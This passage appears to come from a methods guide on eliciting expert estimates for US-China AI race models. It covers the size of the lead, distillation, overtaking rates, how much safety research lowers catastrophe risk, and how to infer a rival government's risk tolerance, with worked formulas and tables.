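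The gap almost disappears on easy tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 solved 96% and GPT-5.5 solved 99%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The gap also varies by field. In July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described the release of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was well behind in hacking. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A modeller who cares about military uses should ask experts about the lead in cyberattack capability, even though a general index is easier to find.

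Percentage gaps are the least useful figures for a race model. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The top American model was 39 points ahead, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that users would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% is those 39 points divided by a score of roughly 1,450, but the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the gap to 1.6% without changing any model. The gap has still narrowed on this measure since May 2023, when it was more than 300 points, equivalent to a preference of about 85%. But users who ask everyday questions may not notice an advantage that matters for weapons or research.

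Epoch AI's second estimate, an average lag of four months since January 2026, compares models whose weights anyone can download with models whose developers keep the weights private. Modellers can also mistake this for a comparison between countries, because most of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

### What released models hide

Most of these figures describe models that developers have released or at least shown to outsiders. The lead inside the labs equals the public lead plus the time the leader holds back its models, minus the time the follower holds back its own. With a public American lead of seven months, the internal lead is ten months if American labs hold models back for four months and Chinese labs for one, and four months if those delays are swapped.

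Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 study, it scored 57% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in that comparison, scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Comparing only generally available models would therefore have missed almost half of the American advantage on that test. Information about China may also get worse, since Anthropic reports that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models proprietary.

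Lab employees know their own company's waiting time but may not be free to disclose it. Organisers can ask other experts for a range of waiting times on each side and add these to the public lead. An expert who instead gives one figure for "the true lead" may be quoting an unadjusted public benchmark.

### How copying shortens a lead

Chhabra told the podcast that the American lead would be closer to 18 months without distillation. To distill, a Chinese lab first trains its own model, then sends large numbers of questions to a rival's model, such as Claude or GPT, and trains on the answers. By Chhabra's figures, distillation shortens the lead by 9 to 12 months.

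The 18 months is an estimate for a situation that nobody has observed, and it comes from a company that lobbies for action against distillation. Baker agreed that distillation helps Chinese labs but thought they would have very capable models without it, and noted that each American company can see distillation only on its own platform. The podcast's host, Colin Kahl of Stanford, mentioned smuggled chips and data centres in countries such as Malaysia as other ways for Chinese labs to keep up. The labs might rely more on those if distillation ended.

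Chhabra added that distillation cannot take a follower all the way to the frontier. If so, it shortens a lead without making it much easier to lose, which would explain how the United States could stay in front for years with a lead of only seven months. Distillation also affects the value of a pause, because a leader that stops releasing models gives its rivals nothing new to copy. They may then catch up more slowly than their past record suggests. A leader that stops research but keeps selling its best model doesn't get this benefit.

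A short lead can be dangerous even if the follower never overtakes. Chhabra worries that a rival six months behind will soon reach any given level of hacking ability. In a race model where disaster depends on how capable each side's AI is, the modeller needs the follower's delay as well as its chance of winning.

### From an expert's answer to an overtaking rate

Many models need the chance that the leader is overtaken in any given month. As with κ in Gan's model, organisers can obtain it indirectly by asking, "What is the chance that a Chinese developer overtakes the leading American developer within two years?" If the rate λ is constant, the chance that the leader stays ahead throughout t months is e^(−λt). An expert who gives a chance P of overtaking within t months therefore implies

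λ = −ln(1 − P)/t.

Two invented answers show what this means for a leader deciding whether to pause for six months:

| Chance of being overtaken within two years | Monthly rate | Chance of being overtaken within six months | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 9% | 47 months |
| 60% | 3.8% | 20% | 18 months |

The monthly rate must be higher than 2.5% (60% divided by 24) because it applies only to a leader that has not yet lost its place. For the same reason, doubling the answer from 30% to 60% multiplies the rate by about 2.6.

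Being overtaken within two years also differs from being behind at the end of two years. Suppose the lead can change hands in either direction at 3.8% a month. The original leader has a 40% chance of staying ahead throughout, but a 58% chance of being ahead on the final day, because it may have lost the lead and regained it. The 58% figure is the right input for a model that ends when someone reaches a finish line, and the 40% figure is right for one in which the rival can act as soon as it overtakes.

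### Why the rate may not be constant

A constant rate gives a leader the same risk of being overtaken next month as in a month two years from now, whatever its head start. That is hard to believe if the follower is eight months behind. If nobody can overtake in the first six months and the rate is constant after that, a 30% chance over two years implies about 2% a month for the remaining 18 months, and the risk during a six-month pause that starts now falls from 9% to zero. For a decision about pausing, whether the risk starts immediately matters more than whether the expert said 30% or 40%.

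Organisers can test the assumption of a constant rate by asking experts about two periods. At a constant rate, a 30% chance that the lead ends within two years means a 16% chance that it ends in the first. An expert who says 5% for the first year and 30% for the full two years implies a rate of about 0.4% a month in the first year and 2.5% a month in the second. The modeller can use a separate rate for each year.

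The number of rivals may also change. CAISI noted in its late 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking that more Chinese companies were reaching China's own frontier. If five companies each had an independent 0.5% monthly rate of overtaking the leader, their combined rate would be 2.5% a month. But they depend on much the same supply of chips, so one new export rule could hold back all five.

A single event could permanently change the rate of overtaking. Brandt and Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035 and found them very uncertain about who would have frontier AI. More than 60% thought that a government takeover of a leading lab, or a serious accident, would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. More than 65% thought that a major open-source release would spread it. Organisers could ask experts for the chance of overtaking with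 and without each event, then for the chance of the event itself.

When an expert is unsure of the rate at which leaders are overtaken, the estimated risk to a lead should fall the longer it lasts. Suppose the expert thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a month. The chance of being overtaken within two years is then 46%. If the leader is still ahead after two years, the lower rate becomes more likely, and the chance for the next two years falls to 35%. A modeller who converted the 46% to a constant rate would keep using 46% and overestimate the risk to leads that have already lasted.

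### Will AI research make leads grow?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that leads will become harder to close. The company reasons that labs with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this advantage compounds as AI models do more of the research that goes into building their successors. It cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chris McGuire, one of the CFR fellows, thinks the gap may already be widening for this reason.

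The public figures for 2026 don't yet support the claim that leads compound. CAISI's estimate of the lead fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 to about six for GLM-5.2, and Bloomberg Intelligence's score gap narrowed. This is weak evidence against compounding, because a growing advantage would appear first in models that the labs have not released. But Anthropic complains in its own paper that Chinese labs use American models to speed up their research, which is another reason to doubt compounding. If every developer can rent the same AI researcher, the leader gains little on its rivals except during the months when it keeps its newest model to itself.

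Faster research also makes "months" an ambiguous unit. A rival might need eight months to reach the leader's present level. If AI doubles the speed of both, the rival needs only four months, although the difference in capability is the same. If AI doubles only the leader's speed, then over the next six months the leader makes 12 months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes six, which leaves the rival 14 months behind at its own speed. Experts who answer "four" and "fourteen" may therefore agree about today's gap and disagree only about whose research AI will speed up.

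Most published estimates in months are backward-looking: they measure how long ago American models had the abilities that Chinese models have now. A leader deciding whether to pause needs to know how long its rival will take to match today's best American model. Backward-looking estimates overstate that time if the rival is speeding up. The organisers should ask experts for the forward-looking estimate and specify whether the rival may use the leader's models.

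In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used its LEAP survey to look for signs of this acceleration. The median expert expected the best score on a hard coding benchmark to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. Fast progress in coding could help the leader and its followers equally, and the published highlights include no question about who will lead or for how long.

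### Forecasts of who will still be ahead

The clearest forecast of whether a lead will last comes from users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. In January 2026, the site showed their combined prediction of whose model would rank first on Arena on 13 November that year. They gave Google 41%, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14%, Anthropic 13% and all Chinese organisations together 10%. Google had ranked first in November 2025. The users thought it would probably not be first a year later, but were about 88% sure that one of the four American companies would be.

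A model of companies and a model of countries therefore need very different rates. If we treat the crowd's forecast as covering ten months, the chance of losing first place is about 9% a month for Google and about 1% a month for the United States losing it to China. Both figures are rough, because a leader could fall behind and recover before November. They also measure the lead by users' votes on released models. Still, the forecasters are trying to be accurate and have no obvious stake in either country's lead.

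An earlier crowd, at the RAND Forecasting Initiative, gave a 30% chance that a Chinese model would reach Arena's top three within 12 months. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third in January 2025. One such result doesn't discredit the forecast, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, but it shows that a leader can be caught even when forecasters think it unlikely.

Anthropic's 2028 paper gives much larger numbers without saying how likely they are. In one scenario, the US government tightens its chip controls and stops distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and their lead is growing, so China doesn't match that year's new models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, policymakers do not act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic warns in the introduction that China could overtake the United States in this case, but the detailed scenario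 still has the United States slightly ahead in model capability.

These scenarios come from a company that wants the policies in the first scenario, which would hold back its competitors. They are arguments about what policy can achieve, so a modeller should not treat "12 to 24 months" as an elicited range. A panel could use them as prompts and estimate the lead in 2028 with and without tighter controls.

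Searches up to early December 2026 found no LEAP forecast of which country or company will lead, or for how long, though LEAP would be an obvious place for one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) lists security and geopolitics among LEAP's recent topics. Judging by the order of that list, this seems to have been the fifth survey, published in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses one question from the fifth survey, about when AI will forecast better than the best humans.

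The panel's forecasts of when the race might end affect how much a present lead is worth. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. At the lower overtaking rate in the table above, a leader has only about a 1% chance of staying ahead without interruption until 2050, compared with 70% over two years. The 2050 date may be too late, since the same experts expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours in early May. Either way, experts who expect a two-year race should value today's lead differently from those who expect a 20-year one, even if they agree on its size and on the overtaking rate.

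Forecasters have also studied one cause of persistence. ThinkTankWeekly (2026) summarises a RAND report that compared a Delphi panel with a crowd of forecasters on whether China could build advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, by 2026 and by 2030. The Delphi panel was slightly more accurate. A modeller could connect such a forecast to the lead by asking experts how likely China is to overtake with and without a breakthrough in lithography. For example, if an expert gives a 20% chance of a breakthrough by 2030, a 60% chance that China overtakes by then if it happens, and a 25% chance if it doesn't, the overall chance of being overtaken is 32%. The modeller can update this figure if the breakthrough occurs.

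## How much does safety effort lower the risk?

A leader that gives up part of its lead for safety work needs to know how much that work lowers the risk of disaster. The two-option example used two numbers, a 15% risk for a developer that cuts corners and 5% for one that doesn't. A curve relating safety effort to risk would give a fuller answer. To draw it, the modeller needs to know the risk with little or no effort, how steeply the risk falls as effort increases, and the point at which more effort no longer helps.

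The point at which extra safety work stops lowering risk matters as much as how fast risk falls before then. If risk falls from 75% to 40% in the first year of extra safety work and then stays there, a leader should spend a one-year lead on safety but has no reason to seek a five-year treaty. If risk keeps falling after that year, the treaty could be worth far more than the lead.

### Money, computing power or time?

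Public proposals measure safety effort in different units. Gan (2026) describes two in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment, which means making a superintelligent AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A year later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Advocates of a pause measure effort in months.

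These units do not convert neatly into one another. A lab can buy chips faster than it can train experienced safety researchers. If its computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a fixed 5% share for safety doubles in absolute terms too. But safety learning in Gan's model depends on the share rather than the absolute amount, so the doubling doesn't help. An expert who thinks safety researchers are short of chips would expect it to help a great deal.

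Gan also assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a lab learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. A lab that raised its safety share from 5% to 100% would therefore use 20 times the computing power on safety but learn only 2.74 times as fast, so a year's worth of learning would still take more than four months. Computing power is therefore a poor substitute for time under these assumptions, but Gan did not derive the curve's shape from data.

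The organisers also have to say who gives up the computing power. If it comes from capability research rather than customers, the lab develops new capabilities more slowly, so safety researchers gain time as well as chips. The AI Futures Project's example of compute minimums reserves 25% for safety and 70% for customers, which leaves only 5% for capability research, so much of its effect on risk would come from the slowdown. By contrast, Gan calculates that a well-timed programme that takes computing power only from customers would lower the risk from 75% to 51%, and that customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff.

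Some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of computing power on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research. It expects regulators to have trouble telling the two kinds of research apart, so it proposes that labs publish nearly everything they do with their safety allocation. A lab that used the allocation to improve its models would then also help its competitors. An expert who doubts that labs would use the allocation honestly will draw a flatter curve than one who assumes the full 25% would go to safety.

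Even when safety effort is measured in months, the value of a month can depend on when the work is done. The AI Futures Project argues that time late in the takeoff is worth more, because the danger is greater and more capable AIs can help with the research. Gan's main calculations use the same yield for every month of research. A question about "twelve more months of safety work" should therefore specify which AI models the researchers would have.

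Finally, experts need to know whether to assume that labs keep the same speed. In Gan's model, making safety research 50% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 51% if labs' speed didn't change. But the labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 59%. Both figures are reasonable answers to "How much would better safety research help?" A modeller whose model already computes the labs' response should ask experts for the figure that assumes unchanged speed.

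### From two probabilities to a safety yield

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates its safety yield, σ, from two judgments: a 75% chance of catastrophe if three labs go through the takeoff at full speed, and a 40% chance if they first pause for 12 months while safety research continues.

The first step is to convert each probability P to a cumulative hazard H, the total danger added up over the period:

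H = −ln(1 − P).

A 75% chance converts to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% chance to 0.511. This conversion is useful because safety knowledge in the model reduces the hazard at every later moment by the same proportion, but does not reduce the probability by that proportion.

Each month of research at the usual 5% share multiplies all later hazard by e^(−σ). If the pause itself carried no danger, 12 months of research would have to bring 1.386 down to 0.511, so

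σ = ln(1.386/0.511)/12, or about 0.083 a month.

The pause does carry a little danger, because existing models stay in use and could still cause a catastrophe. Gan's full formula adds this exposure:

h(1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

Here h is the hazard of keeping the first model of the takeoff in use, about 0.0024 a month before any safety research. This hazard adds 0.018 over the year, so the research has to bring the rest down to 0.493. The yield is then 0.086, and each month of research removes 8.3% of the later hazard. The correction is small because Gan puts the pause at the start of the takeoff, when models are least dangerous.

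Suppose that experts agree on 75% at full speed but give anything from 20% to 60% for the risk after the pause. The same formulas give:

| Risk after a 12-month pause | Yield, ignoring exposure | Yield, full formula | Later hazard removed per month | Pause needed to lower the risk to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.152 | 0.157 | 14.5% | 17 months |
| 40% | 0.083 | 0.086 | 8.3% | 33 months |
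| 60% | 0.035 | 0.037 | 3.6% | 95 months |

The highest answer is three times the lowest, but the highest yield is more than four times the lowest, and the pause needed ranges from about a year and a half to eight years. The last column also assumes that the yield stays constant throughout the pause, which is less plausible for longer pauses.

The 60% answer is also above the limit of about 49% that Gan finds for the risk after the pause. Above that limit, no sensitivity of the prize to a head start can explain why labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research. If an expert believed both that labs race this hard and that a year of safety work achieves little, the modeller would have to change the model.

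Experts who disagree about the level of risk can still agree about the yield. In Gan's lower case, the risk falls from 25% to 10%, a drop of 15 percentage points instead of 35, but the simpler formula gives a yield of 0.084, almost the same as before. Comparing experts by percentage points would wrongly suggest that one of them has much more faith in safety research.

The organisers therefore need to keep each expert's two answers together. If the expert who gave the 60% puts the full-speed risk at about 86%, the yield is 0.065. Combining that 60% with another expert's full-speed risk of 75% would lower the yield to 0.037, which neither expert believes.

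### What the 40% originally meant

In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the 40% is the risk under a "safety case" regime, in which outside assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk and the government enforces a limit. The group estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, and thought the United States could run this regime while staying ahead. Gan turned the regime into a 12-month pause, to match that year, and describes this as a modelling assumption. The AI Futures Project did not estimate the effect of such a pause.

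Unlike a pause, a safety-case regime could reward companies for using safer but more expensive designs, monitoring their AIs closely and withdrawing a model that they caught misbehaving. Gan attributes the whole fall from 75% to 40% to a year of research. If these measures account for part of it, a yield of 0.086 is too high for a pause.

The AI Futures Project prefers its regime to a fixed compute limit partly because it would slow development late in the takeoff, when the group considers time most valuable. Gan instead puts the pause at the beginning. If the group is right about timing, an early pause of the same length would lower the risk only to somewhere above 40%.

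### Other expert answers

In its ninth LEAP survey, run in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within a five-year period. Assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 1% chance of this by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the medians were 5% and 10%.

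The slow and rapid scenarios involve AIs with different capabilities, so comparing the two forecasts doesn't show how much safety work would lower the risk in either scenario. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts may also have already allowed for some safety effort. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before a catastrophe on this scale, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

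Estimates that vary the effort itself come from Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. It describes five situations with different amounts of political will and time for safety work:

| Plan | Who acts | Time or effort available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
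| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of its lead |
| D | A small team inside a company | Limited computing power and little support |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A. If the ten years of Plan A accounted for the whole difference, the average yield would be about 0.025 a month, less than a third of Gan's. One explanation is that later months of effort help less than the first ones. That would be a good reason not to extend Gan's constant yield beyond the year used to calculate it. At that yield, ten years of research would lower the risk to about 3%.

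However, Plan A also has a slow, controlled takeoff and cooperation between governments, so time is not the only difference. The estimates are also one person's judgments. The AI Futures Project's 75% matches the figure for Plan E, but this is weak confirmation because the two figures may not be independent. The project's post refers readers to risk estimates for a "Plan C+" and a "Plan D", which use the same system of letters.

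The best example of how to word a safety question comes from biology. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They asked for this estimate first under current conditions, then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

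The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They then also assumed that AI companies would keep their models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and that the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both safeguards, the median fell to 0.4%. On these medians, the safeguards remove about 68% of the total risk and 89% of the risk that AI had added.

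These questions name an AI capability, a set of safeguards, an outcome and a year, and only the safeguards change between the last two answers. A race modeller could copy this format almost exactly, mainly adding several amounts of effort, because safeguards that are either present or absent give only two points on the curve relating effort to risk. Organisers should also calculate each expert's reduction before taking a median, since the difference between two medians may not match the typical expert's difference. LEAP's organisers likewise calculated individual figures first when they measured the share of all catastrophic risk that respondents attributed to AI.

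The biology experts badly misjudged how soon AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. The error is a reason to be cautious about the experts' grasp of AI, though it does not directly discredit their estimates for the safeguards, which assumed that AI had the dangerous ability regardless of when it arrived. Nobody has yet been able to check the safeguard estimates in the same way.

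### Do these answers carry any information?

Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. An engineer can estimate how much a second valve lowers the chance of a leak by counting leaks, but there is no such count for AI takeoffs, so experts have to rely on arguments. Gan cites one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who holds that safety researchers can achieve much more with current AI models than they could with earlier ones. Anyone who accepts this should expect the same research effort to lower the risk more than before, but the argument doesn't establish how much more. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that an expert who answers 40% is expressing a general mood about AI.

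The sceptic can also object that safety effort may hardly change the risk. Alignment might be so easy that even a careless developer succeeds, or so hard that no realistic amount of work is enough. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that AI is safe whatever anyone does, a 30% chance that disaster is certain whatever anyone does, and a 50% chance that effort matters. In that last case, the expert puts the risk at 90% at full speed and 20% after a year's pause. The expert's overall risk is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 75%, at full speed and 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%, after the pause.

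These invented beliefs reproduce the two figures that Gan used, but they imply a very different curve:

| Length of pause | Risk with Gan's constant yield | Risk with the expert's three possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 40% | 40% |
| 24 months | 18% | 31% |
| 60 months | 3% | 30% |

The last column assumes that, if effort matters, research keeps removing hazard at the same rate, and it leaves out the small danger during the pause. A second year of pausing lowers the risk by 22 percentage points on Gan's curve but by only 9 on this expert's. Organisers cannot tell these curves apart from two answers, so they should ask for at least a third, such as the risk after 24 months or after five years.

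An expert's long-range risk estimate also limits what else they can consistently believe. Someone who expects a 7% risk after ten years of serious safety effort, as Greenblatt does, can give at most a 7% chance that disaster is certain even with that much work. An expert who thinks that chance should be higher has a reason to reconsider the estimate, and the organisers can point this out without any data on past takeoffs.

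People who make decisions about AI already assume some curve relating safety effort to risk. A lab that uses 5% of its computing power for safety is acting as if the next 5% would be more useful elsewhere. Gan's work on regulation gives a more exact example, in which a government promises to keep the hazard below about 5% a month across three companies and to delay no AI capability by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable model's hazard would be about 57 times too high by the end of the takeoff, so keeping both promises would require research to halve it nearly six times.

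At the fitted yield, with all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, counting the 18-month takeoff and the year of delay. If the yield of safety research is below 57% of Gan's fitted value, no rule would let the government keep both promises. Even at 57%, no computing power would be left to develop AI, and the workable plan Gan constructs needs 69%. A government that made both promises would be relying on a minimum yield, whether or not it had asked anyone for an estimate. An expert who expects a 60% risk after a year's pause would advise against making both promises, because the yield implied by that estimate would push the minimum time past 30 months.

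This reply is a reason to ask the question, but it does not make the answers accurate. It is also a reason to ask experts separately how likely it is that risk hardly responds to effort, and how quickly risk falls if it does respond. An average yield would hide the first answer, which could matter more to a government considering a long pause. Separate questions also let experts say what evidence would change each answer. For example, a safety method that kept working as models became more capable might persuade a pessimist that effort matters, without showing how many months of it would be enough.

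## How much risk will a rival accept?

Suppose an expert on Chinese politics says that Beijing has an enmity of 0.3, and also that it would accept a 20% risk of disaster to raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7. In the two-option example, these answers contradict each other. Careful work carries a 5% risk there, so the highest risk D that a player with enmity e would accept for the better odds is

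D = 1 − 0.95(1 − 0.5e)/(1 − 0.3e).

A player with an enmity of 0.3 accepts a risk of up to about 11%. With an enmity of 0.6, it accepts up to about 19%, and it would need an enmity of about 0.64 to accept 20%. Risk tolerance follows from a player's values and beliefs, so it is not a separate input.

A modeller who overlooks this may count the same motive twice. For example, a program might take two inputs, enmity and a "tolerance", which is the amount of added risk that the player ignores. An expert who thinks Beijing badly wants to win enters an enmity of 0.6 and a tolerance of 14 percentage points, which is the added risk that this enmity already implies. The simulated Beijing then ignores the first 14 points and accepts another 14 because of its enmity, so it cuts corners at risks of up to 33%, although the expert meant 19%.

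Questions about tolerance are still useful because they are closer to real decisions than the gambles used to estimate enmity. The organisers can ask for tolerance and calculate enmity from it, or ask for both and point out any conflict between the expert's answers. An expert may insist that a particular leader is more reckless than the country's interests explain, perhaps because the leader would lose office if the country fell behind. Such a leader values a rival's victory less than the country does, which calls for a higher e.

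### Tolerant, or just unworried?

A player may accept a dangerous policy because it doesn't believe in the danger. For each risk that a player might attach to cutting corners, the formula gives the lowest enmity at which it would do so:

| Risk the player believes it is taking | Lowest enmity at which it cuts corners |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 15% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.94 |

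An observer who puts the risk at 15% and sees a rival cut corners would infer that the rival's enmity is at least 0.45. But if the rival thinks the risk is 8%, its enmity could be as low as 0.15. Good evidence that the risk is really 15% would persuade a rival with an enmity that low to stop cutting corners, but not one with an enmity of 0.6.

Donald Trump's remarks in September 2026 show how easily a leader's estimate of a risk can be confused with his willingness to accept it. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who bring up scenarios that will not happen. He also said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. The remarks don't show what risk of disaster he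 would accept if he thought those scenarios could happen, though a reader in Beijing might conclude that he would accept a high one in order to win.

The risk a player will accept also depends on its beliefs about the odds of winning. If a player with an enmity of 0.3 thinks that cutting corners would raise its chance of winning to 0.9 instead of 0.7, it will accept a risk of about 17% instead of 11%. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when miscalculation is more likely.

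*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who believed that AGI gives a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

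To separate values from beliefs, organisers can ask experts how dangerous a named leader thinks cutting corners is, how much the leader thinks it improves the chance of winning, and which gambles the leader would take. Modellers can then calculate the leader's risk tolerance from the answers.

### Modelling an opponent's decision

Game theorists usually assume that each player knows the other's payoffs, or at least how likely each possible set of payoffs is. They then look for an equilibrium, which can change completely with the payoffs. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma and finds that each does best to sabotage the other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that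 restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries, but a modeller can't infer Beijing's payoffs from either result.

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks set out in a 2009 paper of that name, drops the assumption of shared knowledge. The analyst advises only one side and treats the opponent's choice as an uncertain event. To estimate the probability of each choice, the analyst writes down the opponent's decision problem, replaces each unknown value or belief with a distribution, draws from those distributions many times and records how often each option is best for the opponent.

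In a small invented example, experts think a rival's enmity is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. They think the rival puts the risk of cutting corners at 10%, 15% or 25%, with the same probabilities. If the rival believes the risk is 10%, it cuts corners at all three levels of enmity. If it believes 15%, it cuts corners only when its enmity is 0.5 or 0.7, which has a 70% chance. If it believes 25%, it never does. The chance that the rival cuts corners is therefore 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 58%.

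Using only the averages would give a different answer, because a player with the average enmity (0.5) and the average believed risk (16.5%) works carefully, though only just. The calculation also assumes that enmity and believed risk are unrelated, but leaders who badly want to win may persuade themselves that the risk is small. If the most hostile version of the rival always holds the lowest estimate of risk, and the least hostile the highest, the chance of cutting corners rises from 58% to 70%.

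The rival's choice also depends on what it expects the analyst's side to do, which depends on what it thinks that side expects the rival to do, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues let the analyst stop this regress after a step or two, once there is no information to support another distribution. In a race model, most experts can probably go only one step. They may have a view on whether Beijing thinks Washington will cut corners, but few will have one on what Beijing thinks Washington expects Beijing to do.

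### Rankings instead of numbers

Experts who won't put a number on a foreign leader's values may still be able to say which option that leader would prefer. Chen Wang and Vicki Bier (2013), in *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments*, developed a method for this in counterterrorism. Each expert ranks possible targets by how attractive they would be to an attacker. Wang and Bier then calculate which weights on the targets' features, such as expected deaths, would produce those rankings. Differences between the experts' rankings give the weights a spread, so the method doesn't push experts towards a consensus.

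A race modeller could ask experts to rank three options as a named government would: (A) an even chance of winning with a 5% risk of disaster, (B) a 70% chance with a 15% risk, and (C) a 90% chance with a 30% risk. In the two-option formula, each possible ranking corresponds to a band of enmity:

| Ranking, best first | Enmity |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | Below 0.45 |
| B, A, C | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| B, C, A | 0.62 to 0.81 |
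| C, B, A | Above 0.81 |

If four of ten experts give the first ranking, three the second, two the third and one the last, the modeller has a rough distribution for enmity without asking anyone for a number. The other two possible rankings, which put B last, match no level of enmity. An expert who gives one of them may have made a mistake, or may think the government cares about something the formula leaves out. Wang and Bier allow for such features, which matter to the adversary but which the analysts didn't think to list.

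The distribution still reflects the experts' beliefs as much as the government's tolerance for risk. Ten experts who rely on the same news coverage could agree on a ranking and all be wrong.

### Bueno de Mesquita's models

This section has so far treated the rival as a single decision-maker. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, instead treats a government's decision as the outcome of bargaining among the people who can influence it. Country experts list these people and groups, place each one's preferred outcome on a numerical scale, and rate its power and its salience, meaning how much it cares about this issue compared with others. His model then simulates rounds in which the actors press one another to shift position.

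The simplest forecast from such ratings multiplies each actor's power by its salience and takes a weighted average or median of the positions. In this invented example, the position is the highest risk of disaster the actor would accept for a rise in the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7:

| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | 5% | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
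| Technology ministry | 15% | 60 | 80 | 4,800 |
| AI companies | 25% | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |

The weighted average is about 14% and the weighted median is 15%. Suppose a serious AI accident raises the security officials' salience from 40 to 90. The average falls to 11% and the median to 5%, even though nobody's position has changed. A government's risk tolerance can therefore change quickly without a change of leader or opinion, and a modeller who had asked only for "China's tolerance" could not predict this.

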